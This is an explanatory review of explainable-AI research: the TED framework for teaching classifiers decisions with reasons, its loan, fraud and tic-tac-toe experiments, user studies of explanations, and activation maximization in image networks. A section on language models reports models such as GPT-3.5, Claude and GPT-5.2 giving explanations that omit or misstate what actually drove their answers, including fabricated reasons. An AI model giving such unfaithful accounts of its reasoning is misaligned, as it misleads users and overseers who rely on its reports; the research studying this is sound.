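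Merging subdivides the original classes, so here "approve" becomes two classes and "deny" becomes three. The model will never approve someone because of too much debt unless the training data contain such a case.

However, splitting each decision into classes by reason can change the decision. Suppose the model gives an applicant a probability of 40% for "approve, high salary", 35% for "deny, too much existing debt" and 25% for "deny, insufficient salary". The most probable class is an approval, although the two denials together have a probability of 60%. A bank could avoid this by adding up the probabilities for each decision, choosing the more probable decision, and then picking the most probable reason for it.

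Hind and colleagues expect TED to have benefits beyond the explanations themselves. Before anyone applies, the bank has a complete list of the reasons it might give for a denial, and an auditor could review that list. Applications with the same reason should have similar features, so an outlier might point to a biased decision or a lack of data. They did not test either idea. Since the model handles each reason as a number, the bank could also word it plainly for first-time borrowers and technically for loan officers.

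### Shared layers and nearest neighbors

Merging is only one way to predict decisions and reasons together. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, tried two others.

In multi-task learning, a neural network uses the same early layers for both tasks and then has separate final layers for the decision and the reason. Training minimizes

loss_Y + λ · loss_E,

where each loss measures the errors on one task and λ sets how much the reasons count. Unlike with merged classes, nothing in this design stops the network from combining a denial with a reason for approval.

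The other approach represents each applicant by an embedding, a list of numbers taken from the network's last hidden layer. For a new applicant, the program finds the k training applicants with the nearest embeddings and averages their decisions and reasons, giving closer neighbors more weight.

This works only if neighbors are similar in the relevant ways, so Codella and colleagues also trained the embedding on pairs of examples. If f_a and f_b are the embeddings of two examples, the loss for the pair is

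1 − cos(f_a, f_b) if their labels are similar, and

max(cos(f_a, f_b) − m, 0) if their labels are clearly different.

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The first line therefore pulls similar examples together, and the second pushes different ones apart until their cosine falls to the margin m. The labels can be the decisions, the reasons or both. When it uses both, the program adds the two losses.

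Codella and colleagues tested these methods on three public datasets with human judgments that could serve as E. One has about 10,000 photographs, rated for overall quality (Y) and for 11 attributes that matter to photographers (E). Another has 476 molecules, which 49 people rated for how pleasant they smell (Y) and for 19 other perceptions, such as "sour" or "burnt" (E). The third has 2,600 images of skin lesions covering three diagnoses (Y), and a non-expert had sorted the images into 47 groups by visual similarity (E). The table shows how often each method predicted Y correctly, with the quality and pleasantness ratings divided into three levels.

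| Test set | Plain baseline | Neighbors, trained on Y only | Best method using E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photographs | 41.4% | 51.1% | 52.6% |
| 69 molecules | 52.2% | 60.9% | 65.2% |
| 600 skin lesions | 70.5% | 71.8% | 73.3% |

The methods that used E did best on all three datasets, but the middle column shows that much of the improvement came from the nearest-neighbor approach itself. For the molecules, E added three correct answers out of 69. The reported results are also the best over several values of k on the test data, which overstates how well the neighbor methods work. The method that got 65.2% of the molecules right with one neighbor got only 44.9% right with 20. When Codella and colleagues instead measured the average error in the pleasantness ratings, the plain baseline had a lower error than every method that used E.

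*Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019), a workshop version of the paper, repeats the lesion results, in which the best method for predicting the diagnosis (Y) was not the best for predicting the explanation (E). The method that got 73.3% of diagnoses right put only 34% of images in the right explanation group. A multi-task network raised that to 45%, but its diagnostic accuracy was 65%, below the baseline.

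### TED in IBM's toolkit

TED stands for "Teaching Explanations for Decisions" in the 2018 and 2019 papers. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (Hind, Wei and Zhang, 2020) uses "Teaching Explainable Decisions" for the same framework.

IBM included the merged-class version in its open-source toolkit, AI Explainability 360. Version 0.3.0 lists TED under "local direct explanations" and SHAP under "local post-hoc explanations". Arya and colleagues' code groups TED with directly interpretable models. They explain in a footnote that the code is older than their classification of methods, and that "directly interpretable" in the code means only that there is no surrogate, a second model built to approximate the first.

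The researchers also had to create the staff-retention dataset for TED. They described fictitious employees by eight features, such as position, salary competitiveness and time in the job, and wrote 25 rules for when an employee might leave. A program then generated 10,000 employees at random and applied the rules, using the number of the matching rule as the explanation label. Several rules can share one reason, such as "not being paid competitively", because competitive pay differs between positions and parts of the company.

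There is little sign that companies adopted TED. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reviews the first two years of the toolkit of the same name, including its use by a chip manufacturer and a corporate IT department, but none of the case studies mentions TED.

### Tic-tac-toe

The first of the two tests in the 2019 paper by Hind and colleagues used all 4,520 legal tic-tac-toe positions in which the game is not yet over. Four rules, applied in order, determined the preferred move and its reason:

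1. Complete three in a row ("Win").
2. Stop the opponent from completing three in a row on the next turn ("Block").
3. Create two in a row with the third square empty ("Threat").
4. Otherwise take an empty square, preferring the center, then a corner ("Empty").

Suppose X holds the top-left and top-middle squares, O holds the center and bottom-left, and it is X's turn. The top-right square completes X's row and also blocks O's diagonal. Because the rules apply in order, the correct label is "top right, Win". A network that answered "top right, Block" would be wrong, although blocking O is also a good reason for the move.

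Pairing each of the nine squares with each of the four reasons gives 36 merged classes. The researchers trained a small neural network with 200 hidden neurons on 90% of the positions and tested it on the rest. Trained on moves alone, it chose the preferred move 96.5% of the time. Adding reasons to the training raised this to 97.4%, with an explanation accuracy of 96.3%. The 2018 paper by Codella and colleagues reports the same experiment and specifies that the 96.3% counts only answers where both the move and the reason are right.

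The test set had about 452 positions, so the gain in move accuracy is about four boards. If two equally good networks differed on only four boards, one of them would get all four right one time in eight. The test therefore gives good evidence that the network could learn the reasons without getting worse at choosing moves, but very little evidence that learning them improved its choices. An improvement is plausible, since "play the center" covers several unrelated patterns and the reasons separate them.

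Adding explanations can reduce accuracy. In *e-SNLI-VE* (2020), which used written explanations of how an image relates to a sentence, better explanations came with slightly less accurate labels.

### Loan labels rewritten to fit two rules

The second test used about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit, which the credit-scoring company FICO had released for a competition. The original label was whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The data contained no explanations, so Hind and colleagues derived them from two rules that an algorithm had learned from the data. Under these rules, a borrower counts as good in either of two cases:

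- at least 23 satisfactory credit accounts, a risk score of at least 70, and revolving debt of at most 63% of the credit limit;
- at most 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk score of at least 76, and revolving debt of at most 78% of the limit.

This gives eight possible reasons. Two are for good borrowers, one for each rule they can satisfy. The other six are for bad borrowers, who may fail the relevant rule because of their risk score, their debt or both. For example, someone with 30 satisfactory accounts, a risk score of 65 and debt at half the limit fails the first rule because of the risk score alone.

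The rules predict actual repayment only 72% of the time. TED needed decisions and reasons that agreed, so the researchers changed the repayment label for the roughly 28% of borrowers, about 2,800 people, whose label contradicted the rules.

A random forest trained on the changed labels alone predicted them with 99.2% accuracy. After the researchers added the reasons, its accuracy was 99.6% for the repayment label and 99.4% for the reason. Each reason belongs to only one repayment label, so whenever the forest gets the reason right, it also gets the label right.

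These figures measure how well the forest reproduced two short rules, which is easy for a method built from yes-or-no splits on the features. A forest that reproduced the rules perfectly would still be wrong about actual repayment 28% of the time. Because the baseline also used changed labels, the test can't show whether teaching reasons helps or harms predictions of who repays. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that their way of generating the data may have inflated the accuracies.

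### More reasons and more noise

Hind, Wei and Zhang recommend TED for cases where someone makes a decision and gives the reason at the same time. Explaining a recorded outcome is much harder, since a loan application rarely shows why the borrower later defaulted. For their 2020 study, they therefore simulated a loan officer's decisions instead of predicting repayment. They used the FICO data again, without the risk score because it made the explanations more opaque. An algorithm learned new approval rules, and the researchers rounded the thresholds to make them look more human. The officer approves applicants who meet either of these rules:

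- revolving debt of at most 60% of the limit, more than 85% of accounts never delinquent, an average account age above four years, and no delinquency in the past year;
- revolving debt of at most 40% of the limit and no credit inquiry in the past two years.

These rules agree with actual repayment 71% of the time. The basic version has nine reasons, two for approval and seven for denial. For an applicant with debt at 50% of the limit, too many delinquent accounts and a short credit history, the reason for denial includes her debt and the delinquencies but not the short history, because delinquencies come first in the rule. The researchers increased the number of reasons to more than 30 by letting explanations include more of the unmet conditions.

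The second dataset describes 9,999 employees and is modeled on real staff data. One of the researchers, who had 17 years of experience as a manager, wrote rules for when an employee is at risk of leaving, and an algorithm improved them. The final 26 rules fall under eight broad reasons, including a promotion lag, a disappointing evaluation and a mid-career crisis. More detailed versions divide most of these reasons by part of the company, then subdivide them further. Employees who match no rule get the explanation "No Risk".

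People don't apply rules this consistently, so the researchers added two kinds of noise. The first blurs the thresholds. If t is the threshold for a feature, an applicant with value x falls at or below it with probability

g((t − x) / (τσ)), where g(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

σ is the feature's standard deviation and τ sets the amount of noise. Suppose the threshold for high debt is 60% of the limit, σ is 30 points and τ is 0.3. An applicant at 65% then has a 36% chance of not being labeled "high debt", while one at 90% has a 3% chance. Loan officers who set slightly different thresholds would produce a similar pattern.

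The second kind of noise simulates misreadings by moving a feature to a neighboring category with probability ε. If ε is 10%, medium debt becomes low debt in 5% of cases and high debt in another 5%. Either kind of noise can change the decision as well as the reason.

The researchers compared four algorithms. Random forests average many decision trees, while LightGBM builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Logistic regression and support vector machines fit boundaries between the classes. For the noise tests, they used an "oracle" that had access to the original rules as the benchmark.

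| Algorithm | With more than 30 reasons | With noise and nine reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Nearly 100% accurate on decisions and reasons | Close to the oracle |
| LightGBM | Unstable; lost up to 40 points of decision accuracy | Close to the oracle |
| Logistic regression | Steady but less accurate; reasons improved decisions by up to 3.2 points | Below the oracle; declined gradually |
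| Support vector machine | Unstable | Uneven |

LightGBM's loss of decision accuracy is relative to a LightGBM model that predicts only the decision. Hind, Wei and Zhang attribute the loss to instability when there are many classes. Noise does not explain it, since LightGBM handled both kinds of noise well when there were only nine reasons. TED runs with any classification algorithm, but a bank that already uses LightGBM could make its decisions much worse by adding a long list of reasons. It should compare decision accuracy with and without the reasons before switching to TED.

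The success of random forests is less surprising because the reasons come from thresholds on a few features, and trees split on thresholds too. The noise also only moves cases to neighboring categories and leaves the underlying rules in place, so it doesn't represent a loan officer who relies on something the rules leave out.

### Filling in missing explanations

Hind, Wei and Zhang also look at training data in which every application has a decision but only some have a reason. They use the applications that have both to train a model that predicts the reason from the features and the decision. They fill in the missing reasons with that model's predictions, then train TED on the whole dataset as usual.

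One model fills in missing reasons for approvals and another does so for denials. If the bank denied an applicant with a large debt and recorded no reason, only the denial model applies, so she can't get a reason for approval. The denial model might fill in "too much existing debt" because other denied applicants with similar files had that reason.

Accuracy fell slightly when only 10% of the training data included reasons, and moderately when only 1% did. Support vector machines were again the exception. In the credit data, 10% is about 790 explanations and 1% is about 79, each giving one of nine possible reasons. Accuracy also held up when the researchers blurred the thresholds.

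However, they removed the reasons at random. In a real bank, the missing reasons may well be for the difficult cases, where an officer relied on judgment and wrote nothing down. A model trained on the easy cases could then fill in the wrong reason for most of the hard ones, and TED would learn those errors as if people had supplied them.

Language models can learn from data in which only some examples have explanations, without anyone filling in the missing ones. *WT5?!* (2020) trains a text model on examples with and without explanations together. If an example has an explanation, the word "explain" comes before the input and the explanation follows the label in the desired output. Otherwise the desired output is only the label.

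In their 2019 paper, Hind and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the work. An expert could first list all the decisions and reasons, then supply examples of each until the model is confident enough. A program could also choose which cases most need an explanation and ask only about those.

How much work this saves depends on how long it takes to give an explanation. Codella and colleagues cite research in which experts often needed no more time to give a label and an explanation than to give a label alone. But in those studies the experts classified texts and judged search results, where the evidence for a label is usually a passage they have just read. A loan officer may have to combine several figures and choose a reason from a long list, which could take longer.

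People may also give reasons that the features can't support. In *Evidence Humans Provide When Explaining Data-Labeling Decisions*, 75 participants classified 20 photographs and explained their labels in their own words, and 26% of the explanations mentioned things that were not in the image.

### Reasons chosen by fraud analysts

Hind, Wei and Zhang left it to future work to test TED with explanations from people. The closest such tests come from the fraud-detection company Feedzai. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network, JOEL, to predict whether a payment to an online retailer was fraudulent and which reasons applied. Unlike the merged-class version of TED, JOEL can give several reasons at once and computes its decision from its scores for those reasons.

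The researchers first used the retailer's existing fraud rules to label about 9.3 million payments with reasons automatically. For example, a rule that detects customers who tried several different cards in a week produced the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Three fraud experts then reviewed 1,561 payments and chose reasons from the same fixed list.

The table gives the AUC for some of the 12 reasons. AUC is the probability that a payment to which the reason applies gets a higher score than one to which it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

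| Reason | Rule-made labels | Experts' labels, before training on them | Experts' labels, after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP address | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious email | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Mean of all 12 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The network reproduced the rule-made reasons well but did barely better than guessing on the experts' reasons. Training on 1,000 of the expert-reviewed payments improved its predictions for most reasons but worsened them for four. The final test had only 561 payments, so some individual figures may be unreliable, but the drop in the mean from 0.84 to 0.54 is large.

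Some of it may come from the experts, who were right about 60 to 64% of the time in a preliminary check. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the experts understood some of the reasons differently. The rules also had gaps, because the retailer had designed them to catch fraud and few of them corresponded to reasons for trusting a customer.

JOEL is a different model for a different task, so these figures don't measure how accurate TED would be with a loan officer's reasons. They do show that accuracy can be near chance on reasons chosen by experts even when it is high on reasons generated by rules. Most of the evidence for TED is high accuracy on rule-generated reasons.

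Reasons generated by rules can still be useful for a first round of training. In *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability*, Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021) had experts' reasons for only 842 training payments. The best network trained on these alone caught about 15% of fraud while flagging 5% of legitimate payments. The researchers then trained networks on 4.8 million payments with rule-generated reasons, which raised fraud detection above 50% but made the networks' reasons less accurate. The rules and the experts often gave different reasons for the same payment.

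Finally, they adjusted these networks using the experts' reasons, keeping the earlier layers fixed to preserve what the networks had learned about fraud. This reportedly improved fraud detection about fivefold and the reasons by 9%, compared with training on the experts' labels alone.

*DiConStruct* (2024) fills in missing reasons much as Hind, Wei and Zhang do, but starts from people's judgments. Fraud analysts labeled a small set of transactions, and models trained on 1,934 of them estimated the probability that each reason applied to the rest. The final system trained on those probabilities, so a transaction with a 55% chance of being "suspicious" was still treated as uncertain. Filling in a single reason would have made it look as certain as any other.

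## What a taught explanation tells users and what it says about the model

Even if TED reproduced a loan officer's reasons almost perfectly, that would not show whether those reasons help the people who read them or whether they describe how the model reached its decision.

### Reasons written for their readers

Hind and colleagues distinguish four groups who want explanations: people who act on a system's recommendations, such as loan officers; people affected by them, such as applicants; regulators; and the system's builders. In their view, methods that describe a model's inner workings mainly serve the builders. Applicants have the least use for formulas and industry terms, and TED can instead give them explanations worded by a loan officer.

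This advantage is greatest when the features are obscure. Suppose the bank's model uses 300 numbers that another program computed from an applicant's account history. Kernel SHAP might give the largest attribution to column 212, which would mean nothing to the applicant even if the attribution were estimated perfectly. A loan officer who read the same account history might write "irregular income", and TED could learn to output that. The bank also wouldn't have to reveal how the model works, though regulators could still review TED's fixed list of reasons.

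This is a good argument in theory, but Hind and colleagues didn't test it on users. To assess how useful TED's explanations were, they measured how often the model output the correct one. The evidence about users has to come from studies of other kinds of explanation.

### What people like and what helps them

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which was better. The six methods included SHAP, LIME and explanation by example, which shows the training examples that the network represents most similarly to the new case. When explanation by example was one of the two options, participants chose it 89.6% of the time for images, 84.8% for heartbeat recordings and 70.9% for spoken words. For short texts they preferred LIME, which highlights words.

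The study did not cover tabular data, such as loan files, and it measured only which explanations people preferred. Someone shown three ships next to a picture the network classified as "ship" may find the explanation convincing without learning what in the picture the network used.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) tested the content of explanations separately from their format. Members of the public and medical students read about invented patients and the cancer risk that an existing algorithm, QCancer, predicted for them. They saw either a chart of SHAP values or the results of a simpler method, Occlusion-1, shown as a chart or text. Occlusion-1 resets only one feature to a healthy baseline value and measures how much the prediction changes.

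For example, one patient has a predicted risk of 31.9%, and the text attributes 30.8 percentage points of it to her difficulty swallowing. Without that symptom, the algorithm would predict about 1.1%, which is below the 3% threshold for referral in British guidelines. The six effects in the text add up to about 108 points, far more than her predicted risk, because each is calculated as if all her other symptoms remained. A reader who expects the effects to be shares of a total could easily misunderstand them.

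Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more than SHAP, but only its text version did better than the SHAP chart, so they apparently liked the sentences more than the method. That is encouraging for TED, which outputs short phrases, but it also suggests people might rate a TED reason highly whether or not it was true of the model.

Expert ratings have a similar weakness. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP values with text from a language model increased their trust, but the survey didn't test whether the reports improved their diagnoses. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, one clinician approved of a SHAP plot because it "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". By that standard, an explanation that revealed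 something unexpected about the model would lose approval.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues measured how accurately nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The participants judged 65 images each time, first without AI, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanations compared parts of the image with parts of training images, so they were neither SHAP values nor taught reasons.

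| | No AI | Estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The estimate made a large difference. Adding the explanation raised confidence slightly, but its effects on error, agreement and trust were too small to distinguish from chance with ten participants. Some clinicians did better with explanations and others did worse, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as a clinician's experience, predicted which. Participants' average rating of how comfortable they would be using such an algorithm in their own clinic fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 after it.

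The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. In such a task, an explanation can improve accuracy just by making people more likely to accept the model's estimates, even if they learn nothing about the model from it.

Explanations sometimes help. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes research in which radiologists became more accurate with explanations based on the individual case's features than with general prototypes. The explanations influenced them largely without their noticing. The paper also cites evidence that clinicians may say they are skeptical of AI advice and still follow it, which is another reason not to rely on questionnaires.

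People trained in machine learning don't always read explanations carefully either. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and another tool to look for common problems in data and models, and surveyed 197. Participants tended to over-trust the tools, according to a summary by Jude (2020). In an experiment with 119 practitioners, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The tools seem to have replaced some of the checking people would otherwise have done. Experience may help somewhat. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution*, and found that the experts used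 such tools more cautiously than the novices.

Written reasons may be especially easy to accept. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations supporting an AI's answer without examining them closely. TED's reasons are only a few words long, so the effect may be different, but they also give the reader less to check.

### A correct reason that played no part

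TED's explanation is a second prediction, and its score measures how often that prediction matches the reason a person gave or would have given. A model can score high while basing its decisions on something entirely different from the reasons it predicts.

Suppose 500 loan applicants live in a northern postcode and 500 in a southern one. A loan officer denies everyone with a large debt, giving the reason "high debt", and approves everyone else, giving the reason "manageable debt". Large debts are held by 475 applicants in the north and 25 in the south. A TED model trained on similar files might learn to use the postcode alone. It would then output "deny, high debt" for everyone in the north and "approve, manageable debt" for everyone in the south. These outputs match the officer's decision and reason for 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so the model's explanation accuracy is 95%.

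When the model denies one of the 475 northern applicants with a large debt, it outputs "high debt" as the reason. The officer would have said the same, so the test counts the explanation as correct. The applicant does have a large debt, but that isn't why the model denied her. If she paid it all off, the model would deny her again and still output "high debt", whereas if she moved south and kept the debt, it would approve her.

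She has no sign that anything is wrong, whereas the other 25 northern applicants would at least notice, because their debts are small, and could complain.

Better labels would not fix this. Hind and colleagues say TED's explanations will be accurate if those in the training data are accurate and representative. The officer's reasons in this example are accurate and representative, but the model still doesn't use debt.

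They reply to this kind of objection that TED is meant to replicate a human expert's reasoning, not to probe the model's. They consider this more useful to the people who work with the decisions, while methods that examine the model suit its builders. This is a reasonable defense if the bank wants to state the policy that justifies a denial. But "replicate the reasoning" claims too much. Training rewards the model for giving the officer's reasons, and in the example it gives them without following her reasoning, since it used the postcode and she used the debt figure.

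Hind and colleagues also quote European guidance that companies should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or "the criteria relied on in reaching the decision". Here, the criterion the model relied on is the postcode. They add that people prefer simple, general explanations, even over ones more likely to be true. Applicants may well like TED's explanations, then, whether or not they are faithful to the model.

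### Reasons from language models

Language models can give a reason for almost any answer, and they learn to do so largely from text in which people explain themselves. So their reasons could also be what a person would say, with little connection to what determined the answer. Researchers test this by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes as the stated reason implies. TED's accuracy score is computed without changing the input.

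In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example that closely resembles the postcode case. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse: a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of good qualities. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the sexes and left everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills, but never sex.

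To measure this more generally, Matton and colleagues changed or removed one piece of information at a time and recorded how much the distribution of answers shifted. They calculated the correlation between these effects and how often the explanations cited each piece of information. On 30 medical exam questions, the correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of error. In one case, the patient's mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answers more than any other detail, but its explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

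*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives a useful classification of such failures. The researchers insert a thought into a model's reasoning, such as a concern about how people use Einstein's name, and later ask why its answer left out Einstein. The model may disclose the real influence, give an evasive answer, or fabricate a different, specific reason. The postcode model's explanation of "high debt" would be closest to a fabrication, although the model need not intend to deceive.

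Newer models give explanations that are useful on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Other language models, acting as observers, then had to guess its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

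gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they eliminate 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The postcode model would do badly on this test when the similar applicant differs only in debt. An observer who believed the explanation "high debt" would wrongly expect the model to approve an applicant from the same postcode with little debt.

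Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. After the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped observers more in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of gain, a difference the researchers attribute to self-knowledge. But the substitutes still provided about nine tenths of the benefit. A model with no access to the original's workings could therefore supply most of what helped the observers, perhaps because capable models often use similar, sensible criteria.

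A reason that people find sensible may be right fairly often. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, and their edits overlapped more with the parts of the text that people considered important. But human agreement still can't be the test of whether a reason is right, because the postcode model agrees with the loan officer 95% of the time.

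### Taking the labels from experiments

If people's reasons are the wrong standard for faithfulness, researchers can instead train models on facts about the models' own behavior. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to imitate 100 invented people. Each person chose repeatedly between two options of one kind, such as two apartments. Five random weights, such as how much ceiling height mattered, determined each person's choices. This training data included the choices but not the weights.

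The researchers then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was using, and asked it in separate conversations to state them. The stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models could only guess from common sense, and their answers correlated with the same estimates at 0.10 or less. Because the weights were random, a plausible answer was no more likely to be accurate than an implausible one, whereas TED's test rewards plausible answers directly.

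Training on the correct weights for half of the invented people raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. It also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models found the weights by introspection, since training on the choices may also have trained them to give matching descriptions of themselves.

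The experiment closest to TED is in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They used these results as explanation labels to train a copy of the model. On new questions, the copy predicted both parts correctly 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without this training. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model given the same training, scored 58.1%. In another test, the researchers altered activations inside the network instead of the question, and the copy again did best, scoring 64.0% against Llama's 54.1%.

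As in TED, the explanation is a second prediction that the model learned from labels. But here the labels come from experiments on the model, so the accuracy score is some evidence of what influenced its answers. The predictions are still wrong about one time in six in the hint test, and Li and colleagues say that high-stakes uses would always require more rigorous checks. Whether models have special access to their own workings is also unsettled. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) cites a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their outputs are, than that of other models.

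A bank could test TED in a similar way. For every applicant who receives the reason "high debt", it would lower the debt figure, run the model again and check whether that reason disappears. The decision alone could mislead the bank, because the model might still deny the applicant, but now for an insufficient salary. The postcode model would fail this test for all 500 northern applicants. But the bank would find it hardest to test the reasons that attributions can't express, such as "loan information is not trustworthy", because there is no single figure to change.

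## Activation maximization in an image classifier

Activation maximization changes the input and measures the response, like the test suggested above for TED. But it can change every feature at once, repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, and measures the response of a single unit instead of the decision.

### A unit with two inputs

Let a(x) be the chosen unit's activation for the input x. At each step of gradient ascent, a program moves the input a little way along the gradient:

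x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x.

The number η is the step size. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) points out that activation maximization reverses ordinary training, which keeps the images fixed and changes the weights.

Suppose the unit has only two inputs and computes a = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Its gradient is (3, 4) for every input. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.3 to the first input and 0.4 to the second, which raises the activation by 2.5. Every further step raises it by the same amount, so the activation has no maximum.

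In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named the method and dealt with this problem by rescaling the input to a fixed length after each step. An input's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If the fixed length is 1 and the search starts at (1, 0), the first step leads to (1.3, 0.4). That input has a length of 1.36, so the program divides both values by 1.36.

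| Step | Input after rescaling | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.29) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.48) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.80 |
| 4 | (0.74, 0.67) | 4.91 |
| Maximum | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |

At the maximum, the input is proportional to the weights. Erhan and colleagues note that this is true of any unit in the first layer, so a researcher can display such a unit's weights as a picture. In later layers the gradient depends on the input, so the program has to recompute it at every step. The search can also stop at a local maximum, where no small change to the input would increase the activation, although a very different input would give a higher one.

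To see how often this happens, Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random inputs for each unit. They had trained their networks on handwritten digits or small patches of nature photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations, even for units in the third layer. This was not true of the larger networks that came later.

### Neurons, channels, layers and classes

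The search can target a single neuron, a channel or a whole layer. In a convolutional network, a neuron responds to a pattern at one position. A channel averages over all positions, so maximizing it tends to fill the picture with copies of the pattern. *Feature Visualization* uses channels for most of its pictures. For a whole layer, the program maximizes the sum of the squares of all the layer's activations. This objective, known as DeepDream, strengthens whatever the layer already responds to.

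The target can also be a class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) were, as far as they knew, the first to do this for a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. Their network was trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. They maximized the class score rather than the class probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

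Suppose there are two classes with scores of (2, 2), so each has a probability of 0.5. If the search lowers the second score to −3, the probability of the first class becomes

e² / (e² + e⁻³) = 0.993,

although its own score is still 2. The picture would then show what counts against the second class, and it might contain nothing typical of the first. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the probability, and the results were less clear.

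*Feature Visualization* reports the same experience but mentions that the cause may instead be the difficulty of optimizing through the softmax function. An equivalent objective that is usually easier to optimize did no better, which is some evidence against that explanation. Whatever the cause, the score is the safer target for learning what the network associates with a class.

### One network from edges to class scores

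Zhu and Cangelosi applied the method throughout MobileNet, a small image classifier with about 4.2 million weights. They ran 1,000 steps for each picture and used some of the noise-reduction methods described below.

| Part of the network | What the pictures show |
|---|---|
| Convolutional layers 1–3 | Edges, stripes at particular angles, fine textures |
| Convolutional layers 5–8 | Honeycombs, grids, checkerboards, spirals |
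| Convolutional layers 9–12 | Textures like fur and eyes, radial shapes that suggest flowers or faces |
| Class scores | Red and black spots (ladybug), orange and black wings (monarch butterfly), yellow-green clusters (pineapple) |

The first three rows belong to the feature extraction layers and the last to the classification layers. A unit in the middle of the network can respond to a particular arrangement of edges, and a later unit can respond to a combination of those arrangements. The class pictures from MobileNet tend to contain several ladybugs or butterflies instead of one.

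Zhu and Cangelosi described these pictures by eye. The change from edges to grids is easy to see, but saying that a picture "suggests flowers or faces" is more subjective, and they knew what the network had learned to classify when they said it.

A class picture can include things besides the object. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a lawn mower. If a photograph of a mower on a lawn gets a high score, the grass may or may not have contributed, but if the search adds grass to a picture it builds from scratch, the grass probably raises the score.

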